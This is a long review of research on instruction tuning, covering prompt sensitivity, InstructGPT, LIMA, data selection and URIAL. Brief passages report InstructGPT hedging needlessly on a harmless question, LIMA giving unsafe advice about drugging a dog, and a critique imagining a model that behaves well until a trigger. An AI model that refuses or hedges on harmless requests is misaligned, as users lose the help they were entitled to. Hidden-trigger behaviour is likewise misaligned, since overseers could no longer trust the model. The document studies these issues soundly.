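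Webson and Pavlick also found a large effect when they changed the answer words, replacing "yes" and "no" with reversed labels or with arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog". With one good template and 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered their smallest model's score by 22 points, far more than changing the type of template did. A template that asked whether the paragraph started with "the", paired with ordinary yes-or-no answers, often beat a sound instruction paired with "cat" and "dog". So the models did respond to the meaning of words, but more in the answers than in the question.

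The templates produced different scores, so the models weren't simply ignoring their prompts. Webson and Pavlick think a model may combine clues from the prompt and the data in ways a human reader would not. For example, punctuation strongly affected results with irrelevant templates but had much less effect with instructive ones.

### Definitions reduced to a list of answers

Webson and Pavlick varied the prompts for models that others had already tuned or that they themselves had trained briefly on one task. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions during multitask tuning, using Super-NaturalInstructions and a T5 model with 770 million weights.

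In one experiment, they cut each definition down to the list of possible answers. For example, the definition of a task that requires choosing which of two middle sentences makes a short story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks without a fixed set of answers, mostly ones that involve writing text, they deleted the definition. Models tuned and tested this way scored almost the same as models with the full definitions, whether they had seen 10 or 800 examples of each task. The same was true on T0's data, where the 3-billion-weight model scored 60.7 with stripped prompts and 61.9 with the originals. For LLaMA with 7 billion weights, stripping the definitions lowered the score by about three points, compared with a gain of more than 50 from tuning on the classification tasks.

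In the other experiment, they left the definitions alone and put a worked example with a plausible format but an incorrect answer in each tuning prompt. With up to 50 training examples per task, the models did almost as well as those tuned on correct worked examples. A small difference appeared at 200. When they put wrong examples in the test prompts, scores fell, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?". Even the models tuned on wrong examples did worse, so they were still relying on the relation between question and answer in the prompt. This reliance more likely came from pretraining, since tuning on wrong examples would not have taught it.

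Kung and Peng compared the tuned model with random guessing among the permitted answers to find out where the benefit of tuning came from. Before tuning, 27% of the model's responses to classification tasks were permitted answers, and 12.8% were correct. After tuning on a single example per task, 97% were permitted and 43% were correct, compared with 42.6% for guessing. With so little data, tuning had apparently taught the model which answers were allowed but hardly anything about which was correct.

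This is strong evidence that format accounts for most of the gain from very light tuning, at least when models have to write out their answers. It is much weaker evidence about tuning in general, because with 200 examples per task the model's accuracy rose to 52%, about nine points above random guessing. Guessing also provides no baseline for tasks such as writing a summary or a title, which have no list of possible answers to choose from.

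T0's results don't fit the format explanation well either. Sanh and colleagues restricted both T0 and its base model to the permitted answers, so neither could lose points for format, and T0 still scored almost 30 points higher on RTE. Kung and Peng found a smaller effect of the same kind on their own test. T0 gave a permitted answer only 65% of the time and scored 34.0%, below guessing. When restricted to permitted answers, it scored 51.3%, above both guessing and the small Tk-Instruct model, which scored 47.1% under the same restriction. Format therefore explains part of T0's poor performance on Super-NaturalInstructions, but T0 had also learned something beyond format.

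### What the prompts still contained

Kung and Peng's design has a gap because they never removed both sources of information about the task at once. Prompts without definitions still contained two correct worked examples, and prompts with wrong examples still contained a full definition. Two examples are often enough to guess what a task is, so a model could have a good idea of the request without the definition.

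Wang and colleagues' results support this reading. Their 3-billion-weight model scored 49.3 when tuned and tested with two examples in each prompt, and adding the definition raised this to 54.3. Without examples, replacing the definition with a label lowered its score by 24 points. The definition seems to matter most when nothing else in the prompt shows what the task is. People usually write to chatbots this way, stating what they want without giving examples. FLAN's prompts also had no examples, and its performance dropped sharply when the instructions were left out.

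Another possibility is that most of a long definition is unnecessary. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (Yin, Vig and colleagues, 2023) divided the definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions into eight types of content, covering the input, the action to perform and the output. According to Kung and Peng's summary, a model did as well or better after the researchers removed most of this content and kept only the part that expressed what the user wanted. A model can ignore half of a 57-word definition and still follow the instruction, as a person might.

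People are the right comparison for Webson and Pavlick's results too, but their first paper assumed how people would behave instead of testing it. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave similar prompts to human participants. People reliably ignored the irrelevant instructions and did the underlying task well, just as the models had. So a model's good score after a remark about bonito flakes is not evidence that it failed to understand. But when the instructions were deliberately misleading, people followed them and the models did not. T0++ therefore still failed to follow an instruction when it scored 78% on the grammar question. It also failed to follow the user's intent, unless the user asked about grammar by mistake.

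Scrambling an instruction is a more direct test of whether a model uses its content. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions*, had ChatGPT write a list of steps for each task in Super-NaturalInstructions and continued tuning Tk-Instruct with these lists added. The 3-billion-weight model's score rose from 54.4 to 56.3, but when they shuffled the steps, it went back to 54.4. The shuffled lists contained the same words and named the same answers, and the model got the same extra training, so the gain must have depended on the order of the steps. The gain was small, though, and when Wu and colleagues added the lists only in the test, shuffling them lowered the score by just 0.2 points.

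Kung and Peng also report a result that points away from their main conclusion. They tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions with responses from an OpenAI model. It had not been tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions. Each prompt included one worked example and either a full or a stripped definition. With stripped definitions, Alpaca's score fell from 45.1% to 41.7% on classification. On tasks that required writing text, it fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so Alpaca was using much of what those definitions said. Unlike the earlier models, Alpaca had no chance to adapt to stripped definitions during tuning, so its results show whether a model uses the definitions it is given, not whether it could learn to do without them.

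The tuning data may explain part of the difference. In the task collections behind T0 and Tk-Instruct, the same instructions recur with many different inputs, and a model can often infer the task from the form of the input, such as two sentences followed by a yes-or-no choice. In a set like Alpaca's, one instruction may call for a poem and the next for a packing list, so a model that ignores the wording will often write the wrong thing. Kung and Peng did not test this explanation. They also did not test models with more than 7 billion parameters or models trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. They acknowledge that models may already have some understanding of instructions after pretraining, which they did not study.

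## InstructGPT and training on real users' requests

OpenAI trained InstructGPT largely on its customers' requests, rather than on the academic datasets used for FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the same GPT-3 model on the FLAN and T0 data, so their paper directly compares the two kinds of training data.

### How the training worked

The team tuned GPT-3 on answers that labelers wrote to about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model on these rankings. The reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts. The team did this for models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

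Only the later stages of InstructGPT's training relied mainly on prompts from real users. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the first stage, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for ranking and all of those for reinforcement learning. These customers typed their prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, while using an early version of InstructGPT.

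### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

In the main test, labelers compared responses to prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data. They preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, plus or minus three percentage points.

GPT-3 might have lost only because a bare request contains no instruction to answer it. Two of the researchers therefore spent an hour each looking for a few-shot prefix that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team used the one with the best reward-model score. Against GPT-3 with this prefix, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%, give or take four points. This one prefix removed a good part of InstructGPT's lead, and it probably wasn't the best possible, since each researcher searched for only an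 hour.

The test prompts also favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier version of it. The team therefore repeated the comparison on prompts customers had written for GPT-3. Many of these prompts are unfinished text for the model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stops after the second. The results hardly changed, though InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. Since these prompts already suited a base model, this suggests that tuning did more than signal that a request needs an answer.

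Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not just learned its trainers' tastes, although both groups came from the same agencies.

### GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0

The team tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from FLAN and about a million from T0++. For each dataset, they tried more than one training setting and kept the version with the highest reward-model score. That score levelled off after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

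Labelers compared each model with a version of GPT-3 tuned only on the demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They preferred InstructGPT in 73.4% of its comparisons, the FLAN model in 29.8% and the T0 model in 26.8%. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

On customers' requests, the FLAN and T0 models scored higher on a seven-point quality scale than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix. Training on almost 900,000 academic examples therefore helped about as much as adding a prefix that someone had found in an hour.

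The demonstration-tuned model beat both with only 12,725 examples, though training went through them sixteen times. Its advantage must come from the requests or the answers in those examples, since it had neither more data nor reinforcement learning.

### What customers asked for

Labelers sorted the customers' prompts by type. The examples below paraphrase ones that the researchers wrote to imitate real use.

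| Type of request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | Reply as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grader |
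| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic someone is being |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of the story supplied |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

Generation and brainstorming account for about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering account for about 18%. Public datasets have nearly the opposite emphasis, because researchers prefer tasks that a program can score. Ouyang and colleagues think the FLAN and T0 models did poorly partly for this reason and partly because public datasets rarely contain as wide a range of inputs as real users provide.

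OpenAI's early customers were an unusual group, since they were admitted from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. But a separate study, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), found a similar gap between benchmarks and users' requests in a large collection of conversations with GPT models. It reports that users often ask for help with design and planning, which benchmarks mostly neglect or treat differently.

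These results limit what the earlier experiments with FLAN and T0 can show. Both models improved on held-out tasks, but those were academic tasks with short, checkable answers. Training on many tasks in many wordings was not enough to produce the responses that customers' requests called for.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) also reports a gap in the other direction. GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 49.5 on that collection's held-out tasks, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model that had only supervised tuning. Each kind of training data worked best on requests similar to it, so these comparisons do not show that InstructGPT learned a general ability to follow instructions that the other models lacked.

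### Requests or answers

OpenAI's comparison changed both the requests and the answers. A FLAN answer is often a single label, whereas InstructGPT's labelers wrote theirs to be helpful. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, provide some evidence on which change matters more. They tuned a separate copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve datasets and had GPT-4 compare the responses with those of OpenAI's Davinci-003.

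| Tuning data | Average answer length in tokens | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 31 | 3.2% | 50.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 39 | 4.2% | 49.7 |
| Dolly (requests and answers written by people) | 91 | 13.7% | 45.6 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 21.9% | 45.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 63.1% | 46.9 |
| ShareGPT (users' prompts with chatbots' answers) | 358 | 70.5% | 49.3 |

The difference between academic data and users' prompts is even larger here than in OpenAI's experiment, but the scores on MMLU's exam questions are close. GPT-4 tends to favour long and varied answers, though, and the ShareGPT answers are more than ten times as long as those in Flan 2022.

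The two Alpaca datasets are the most informative pair. GPT4-Alpaca uses the same instructions as Alpaca but has answers from GPT-4, which raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%. The instructions can't explain that increase, but GPT-4's answers could be better or just longer.

InstructGPT's demonstrations were fairly short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts the labelers wrote and 88 for customers' prompts, so length probably matters less in OpenAI's comparison. Still, the safer conclusion is that tuning data needs both suitable requests and the kind of answers users want.

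### Evidence that GPT-3 already had the abilities

OpenAI suggested that tuning unlocked abilities the model already had, because tuning took so little training. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. Tuning on the demonstrations took 4.9, about 0.13% of that, and reinforcement learning took 60.

InstructGPT's responses to requests unlike its training data are better evidence for this view than the amount of computation. Over 96% of that data was in English, and very little of it concerned code. Yet when the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French, while GPT-3 produced several more story assignments. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, InstructGPT explained it, though not quite correctly, while GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options.

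Ouyang and colleagues say that GPT-3 can do such tasks with more careful prompting, and that it answered the code question about half the time without it. InstructGPT almost certainly learned French during pretraining. Tuning seems to have changed what the model does when it receives a request, and the change carried over from English to French. That would be easy to explain if GPT-3 already processed requests in the two languages similarly, but the experiment didn't test this.

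The team also tried the frog request in Swedish. InstructGPT wrote the story, but mostly in English. The Swedish prompt did not specify a language for the story, as the French one had. The model followed the instruction but missed an obvious part of the intent. This is only one example, and GPT-3 may have been better at French.

The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. The training data wasn't all in English either. It had about 110,000 items, so even if 99% were in English, as the team thinks possible, about 1,100 were in other languages.

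*Self-Instruct* is stronger evidence for elicitation, because GPT-3 generated nearly all of its own tuning data. The researchers wrote 175 tasks, showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, and asked it to write more. They then had it write inputs and answers, filtered out invalid or repetitive material, and tuned GPT-3 on the remaining 52,000 instructions. When they checked a sample of 200, only 54% were valid in every respect.

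This tuning raised GPT-3's zero-shot score on the held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9. The first score was low partly because GPT-3 failed to stop after answering. In the original Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, GPT-3 had scored 45.0 when the prompt included two worked examples, so it could already do much of what the tuning brought out. On a new set of requests designed to resemble what users want, human raters put the self-tuned model only five points behind the early InstructGPT and well ahead of GPT-3 tuned on public datasets.

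Since GPT-3 wrote the answers itself, the tuning could hardly have given it new knowledge. The tuning relied on human help with the 175 tasks and the filtering, but not on requests from real users. Varied requests of a similar kind were apparently enough to bring the model close to the supervised version of InstructGPT.

### What a preference can show

The labelers' preferences reflect more than how well a response followed the user's intent. According to their instructions, a helpful response used clear language, avoided rambling and answered the question the user "meant to ask", even if the user had worded it badly. For most tasks, though, the labelers had to give truthfulness and harmlessness more weight than helpfulness. In borderline cases, they chose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The user's intent was unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts.

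InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in substance as well as style. Labelers judged specific features of each response and found that InstructGPT attempted the wrong task less often and kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often. When a task required using only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

But some of what InstructGPT learned had little to do with what users wanted. When the researchers asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspect it learned to hedge like this because they had told labelers to reward humility.

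Labelers also preferred InstructGPT even though tuning had made it worse at some tasks. Its zero-shot score for translating French into English fell from 38.9 to 34.3 BLEU, and its score on DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning about a passage, fell from 27.5 to 15.2. These losses were larger before the team mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, a change that hardly affected the labelers' preferences.

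The preference for the smallest InstructGPT model over the largest GPT-3 therefore doesn't mean that the smaller model was more capable. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested models from both families on removing offensive words from a sentence, a task with a checkable result. Size mattered far more than tuning on this task. At 175 billion weights, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and InstructGPT 35.6%, while an InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion weights succeeded 2.5% of the time.

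Neither the win rates nor these examples show whether training created new ability or elicited existing ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) also warns against inferring the answer from the training method. InstructGPT's training included both good demonstrations, which can teach a model something it would not have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning that kept the model close to its starting point, which may only strengthen existing behaviour.

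*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) assumes the elicitation view. It models post-training as learning to send each request to the right circuit from pretraining, and cites experiments on other models in support. But this is an assumption in a mathematical proof, and the paper does not test whether it holds for InstructGPT.

A direct test would need to measure what GPT-3 could produce with the best possible prompt, or over many attempts at the same request. Ouyang and colleagues report results for one prefix. InstructGPT still did better than GPT-3 with that prefix, but the difference could come from something InstructGPT learned in tuning, or from an ability GPT-3 already had that a better prompt would have brought out.

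## LIMA and tuning on one thousand examples

If the ability to answer requests comes from pretraining, a small amount of tuning should bring it out. *LIMA* (Zhou et al.) tested this by tuning the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without preference tuning.

LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (the training that adapts a model to its users) "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, a base model can already produce many kinds of text, and tuning teaches it to pick the kinds that suit an assistant. If so, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to "sufficiently tune" a base model, and LIMA's experiment tests this corollary.

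### The examples

| Source | Examples | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |

The researchers wanted varied prompts but responses that all read like those of a helpful assistant. They took the top answers to highly rated questions on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, dropping answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. In wikiHow articles, they changed the usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer". The answers they wrote themselves often acknowledged the question first. They also included 13 prompts with some harmful content, paired with responses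 that refused at least part of the request.

LIMA's training set contains about 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them from wikiHow. FLAN's tuning run used more than 300 times as many, though LIMA went through its data several times. The researchers chose the final version by hand, from between the fifth and tenth passes, because the usual measure, how well a model predicts text it has not seen, was misleading. As training continued, the model got worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange answers, while its own responses got better.

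### The human study

A second group of the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the other 70 came from Reddit. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and could answer that neither was significantly better. A critical forum post from 2023, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, lists the percentages plotted in the paper's chart.

| Other model | LIMA better | Neither | Other model better | LIMA equal or better |
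|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |

The paper's abstract reports the last column, including the 43% against GPT-4, and the news site The Decoder ran the headline *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level*. More than half of that 43% are ties. In the comparisons that weren't ties, workers preferred GPT-4 76% of the time. The forum post estimates 71%, by assuming that workers had a slight preference even when they declared a tie. By either figure, LIMA was well behind GPT-4, though it was somewhat ahead of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

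Most of these comparisons reveal little about tuning, because the other models were built on different base models. The exception is Alpaca 65B, which the researchers made by tuning the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. LIMA beat it with 1,000 examples. Alpaca had only about five times as much response text, however, because its training responses average about 65 tokens and LIMA's about 685. LIMA probably also learned to write longer answers, which judges tend to like.

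The study did not include the untuned LLaMA, so it doesn't show how much the 1,000 examples changed.

### The forum critique and its replies

The post's main criticism is that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, so their evidence is almost entirely about which responses people liked. They did test LIMA on 30 potentially sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its responses safe, but the critic points out that they chose most of the prompts themselves and never tested the other models on them.

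One commenter replied that human judgment is usually better than benchmarks, which may be badly designed or have leaked into the training data, and that any competition with GPT-4 was notable. Another said that tests such as MMLU measure capabilities that this kind of training rarely improves. That is a good reply, because the hypothesis predicts that tuning will add little knowledge. However, tests of whether a response meets the stated requirements would have been more relevant than MMLU, and the reply doesn't apply to them.

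The critic also argued that the hypothesis is probably false. Harmful and deceptive people wrote some of the text that base models learn from, and a small set of good answers could also have come from a writer who behaves well until something later triggers bad behavior. A commenter on *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objected that the hypothesis doesn't claim that tuning rules out every bad response. The critic replied that the argument was aimed at the corollary, but conceded that the LIMA paper never defines "sufficiently". If 80% safe responses are sufficient, LIMA passes, but without such a standard, no result could refute the corollary.

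### Requests unlike the training data

Zhou and colleagues also examined 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated half excellent and found that six failed to meet the prompt's requirements. But for 43 of the 50 prompts, the training data contained an example with a somewhat similar format, such as a letter or a piece of advice.

They therefore added 13 prompts with no such match to the seven they already had. Of LIMA's responses to these 20 prompts, four failed, seven passed and nine were excellent. In one, LIMA wrote a stand-up routine about a power company in the style of the comedian George Carlin. The researchers conclude that LIMA seems to do about as well outside its training data as within it. With only 20 cases, though, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%.

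The test prompts also came from sources similar to those of the training prompts. Two groups of researchers wrote them, based on their own interests and those of friends, and the paper acknowledges "significant contact" between the groups beforehand. LIMA's results in the human study may therefore not hold for requests from a wider public.

LIMA did less well when a request required inferring the user's intent. It was more likely to give an unsafe response when the harmful intent was implicit. For example, one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog without the neighbour noticing, and LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

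### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, the researchers tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of each tuned model's responses from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of prompt variety, LIMA compared tuning on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers with tuning on 2,000 wikiHow articles. Both sets were well written, but every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. The model tuned on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher, although the two sites differ in other ways. To test the effect of answer quality, LIMA compared filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and filtering raised the score by half a point.

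To test the effect of quantity, LIMA increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange answers up to sixteenfold, and the helpfulness score hardly changed. As with Super-NaturalInstructions, more examples of the same kind added little. Because all the added examples came from one source, the result doesn't rule out gains from other kinds of data. A single grade for helpfulness could also miss gains on harder or more specific requests.

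### Thirty conversations and six formats

None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation with several turns. LIMA could still refer back to earlier messages, but in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow the user within three exchanges. The researchers then wrote 10 dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comments, and tuned a new model on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

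Zhou and colleagues see this jump as evidence that pretraining had already taught the model to converse. The first version's partial success supports that claim more directly, because that version was tuned without dialogue examples. But the size of the jump also shows how much the model's default behaviour depended on 30 tuning examples.

The paper's appendix reports that, in early tests, LIMA often ignored requests for a particular structure. Given five headings for a coffee shop's marketing plan, it wrote a plan under its own headings. After the researchers added six training examples with formatting requirements, none of them a marketing plan, it used the requested headings. They tried only a few such prompts, but the result suggests that a model can learn to answer questions well without learning to follow their exact requirements.

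### From few examples to an existing ability

The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that a small dataset will be enough. But if a small dataset succeeds, that does not prove the hypothesis, because 1,000 examples could also teach the model something new.

The small size of LIMA's dataset is strong evidence that the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but much weaker evidence that its instruction following does. A thousand examples can hardly have taught LIMA the facts it needs for the huge range of subjects that users ask about, so most of that knowledge must come from pretraining. Treating a line of text as a request and answering it is much simpler to learn. A thousand demonstrations might be enough to teach it from scratch, especially to a model that already represents questions and answers well.

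A better test, which Zhou and colleagues did not try, would use the same 1,000 examples to tune a comparable base model whose pretraining text contained few questions with answers. If that model learned to answer requests just as well, the small size of the dataset would not be evidence that the ability was already present.

Varied prompts helped, as they had for FLAN and T0, and this is hard to reconcile with a narrow version of the hypothesis. If tuning taught only a general assistant style, 2,000 good wikiHow articles should have done nearly as well as 2,000 good Stack Exchange answers. The hypothesis can accommodate the result because it refers to "formats" in the plural. Different requests need different kinds of response, and a model may need varied examples to learn which goes with which. But choosing the right kind of response is a large part of following an instruction. If "format"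 includes that choice, the hypothesis includes much of what the other side means by saying that tuning teaches instruction following.

### Selecting small tuning sets

Writing and choosing examples by hand was laborious, so other researchers looked for ways to pick good ones automatically from larger datasets. Many report that tuning on a small selection works better than tuning on the whole dataset. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), LLaMA models tuned on the best 1% of the WizardLM dataset outperformed models tuned on all of it, with GPT-4 as the judge. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports similar results with 10% of a version of Alpaca, choosing examples that were useful as demonstrations in a prompt. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) used only 100 examples. On a score combining a win rate with benchmark results,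 Qwen 3 8B scored 1.59 points higher when tuned on these than on the full Alpaca dataset, though the full dataset produced the higher benchmark score.

Beating the full dataset is a weak test of a selection method, because a random sample might also beat the full dataset. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared four well-known methods with random samples in over 60 configurations, using LLaMA-7B, and no method won consistently across its benchmarks. On Dolly, a dataset written by people, a method called Cherry had the best AlpacaEval results with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Selecting from Alpaca with Cherry also took about 855 minutes of rented computing time, while training on the entire dataset took 120. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) similarly found that, with newer models and larger, more varied datasets, no method consistently beat random sampling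 by more than a point.

These results support the claim that a small dataset is enough, but they give less support to the claim that its examples need careful selection. They don't contradict LIMA's finding that filtering helped, because Zhou and colleagues filtered raw answers from a website, whereas most of these later studies started from data already prepared for instruction tuning. A random sample of a varied dataset is also varied, which may be why careful selection added so little.

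The apparent success of a small training set also depends on the test. Diddee and Ippolito found little or no agreement between AlpacaEval win rates and IFEval scores, and with larger selections the two tended to move in opposite directions. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can pick the response that actually follows an instruction, training on the full dataset consistently beat training on a selected or random subset. *H-MSAE* (2026) describes choosing 50,000 examples from a pool of 939,000 and reports larger gains over rival methods on subjective tests than on objective ones.

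In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used several methods to choose 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection. The model tuned on examples chosen by Cherry's scoring rule had an AlpacaEval win rate of 57.4%, compared with 43.2% for the model tuned on a random sample balanced across sources. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, the first model scored 17.0 and the second 87.9. From the win rate alone, the selection would have appeared to improve the model.

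Their best method selected examples that the base model represented similarly to sample questions from the target tests. With 326,000 examples, it matched training on the whole pool. That is about 6% of the data, but 326 times as many examples as LIMA used. Papers on data selection often report percentages, but success with a small percentage of a very large pool is not evidence that a thousand examples are enough.

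*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled comparison of methods for choosing 500 to 10,000 examples to improve performance on a particular task. Selection often helped with the smallest sets, but its advantage shrank as the sets grew, and random samples often matched or beat popular methods. The researchers also tested untuned models, which many earlier studies had left out, and in some settings even the best selection did not improve on them. In such settings, if a small set does as well as a large one, the reason may be that the model learned nothing from either that the test could detect.

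Other researchers have extended the argument to mathematical reasoning. *LIMO* (2025) proposes that a few hundred detailed solutions can bring out complex reasoning in a model that already has the mathematical knowledge. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites several studies in which fewer than 1,000 examples were enough, and one extreme case with ten. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) disputes how widely this applies. In its experiments, larger tuning sets still helped, except on the hardest questions, where adding more examples was not enough.

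## URIAL and instructing a base model through its prompt alone

LIMA used little data, but it still changed the model's weights. Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of what tuning does by comparing tuned and base models token by token. They then tried to get the tuned models' behaviour from base models with a prompt alone.

### Comparing the models token by token

The tuned model first answers a request $q$, always picking its most probable next token. This produces an answer $o_1, o_2, \dots$. At each position $t$, the researchers gave the base model the request and the answer so far,

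$$x_t = (q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}),$$

and ranked all possible next tokens by the base model's probabilities. The rank of the tuned model's token $o_t$ on this list is its base rank, $\eta$. A position is unshifted if $\eta = 1$, so that both models prefer the same token. It is marginal if $\eta$ is 2 or 3, and shifted if $\eta > 3$, which means the base model would be unlikely to produce that token.

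Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of positions were unshifted between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal, leaving 7.8% shifted. The researchers also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna, another model tuned from it, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct. They put the shifted share at 5 to 7% across the three pairs but give 5 to 8% in their conclusion, which fits the Llama-2 figure better.

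In one example, the answer was "Chihuahua", and the breed's name, weight and length all fell at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and warnings. Most came near the start of the response. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, and that base models already have enough knowledge to follow instructions.

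### What the agreement leaves open

The comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues from the tuned model's words. For example, the base model can name the right dog after "Thank you for asking! The", but given only the question, it might have written another question.

If disagreements were spread evenly, a base model that agreed with the tuned one at 77.7% of positions would match it for only three or four tokens on average before the first disagreement. Disagreements are more common at the start, so the first would usually come sooner. Many would be harmless, such as a different greeting, but an early one can also keep the base model from answering at all.

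Even a small percentage of shifted tokens can include several important decisions. At 6%, a 100-token response has about six tokens that the base model would probably not have written. Some of these are more than stylistic, because "Sorry" or "cannot" can determine whether the user gets any help, and "Here are some" commits the model to answering.

Some of the agreement also arises because grammar and the endings of long words leave little choice about many tokens. Any two competent language models would therefore often agree. The 77.7% would be easier to interpret if we also knew the agreement rate for two unrelated models on the same answers.

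Hewitt and colleagues raise a different objection, that a small number of changes can still be complicated. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. They still think the changes are simple in this case, and support this with an adapter made of three handwritten rules.

Sparse changes also appear after training that has little to do with an assistant's style. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the probabilities hardly changed at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. The first method had no penalty for moving away from the base model, so such a penalty can't explain the sparsity. If training aimed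 at solving hard problems also hardly changes the probabilities at most positions, sparsity is weak evidence that tuning teaches only style.

### A prompt instead of training

A base model that writes its own answers provides a better test. URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment", places the same 1,011 tokens before every request. They consist of a system prompt, which describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and three worked examples. (The prompt is short enough to count as a small program in the sense of Vergara-Browne and colleagues.)

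In the examples, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. Lin and colleagues restyled the answers to resemble those of ChatGPT and similar models, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where appropriate and a closing summary. In the answer about the friend, the assistant declines to help and suggests what to do instead.

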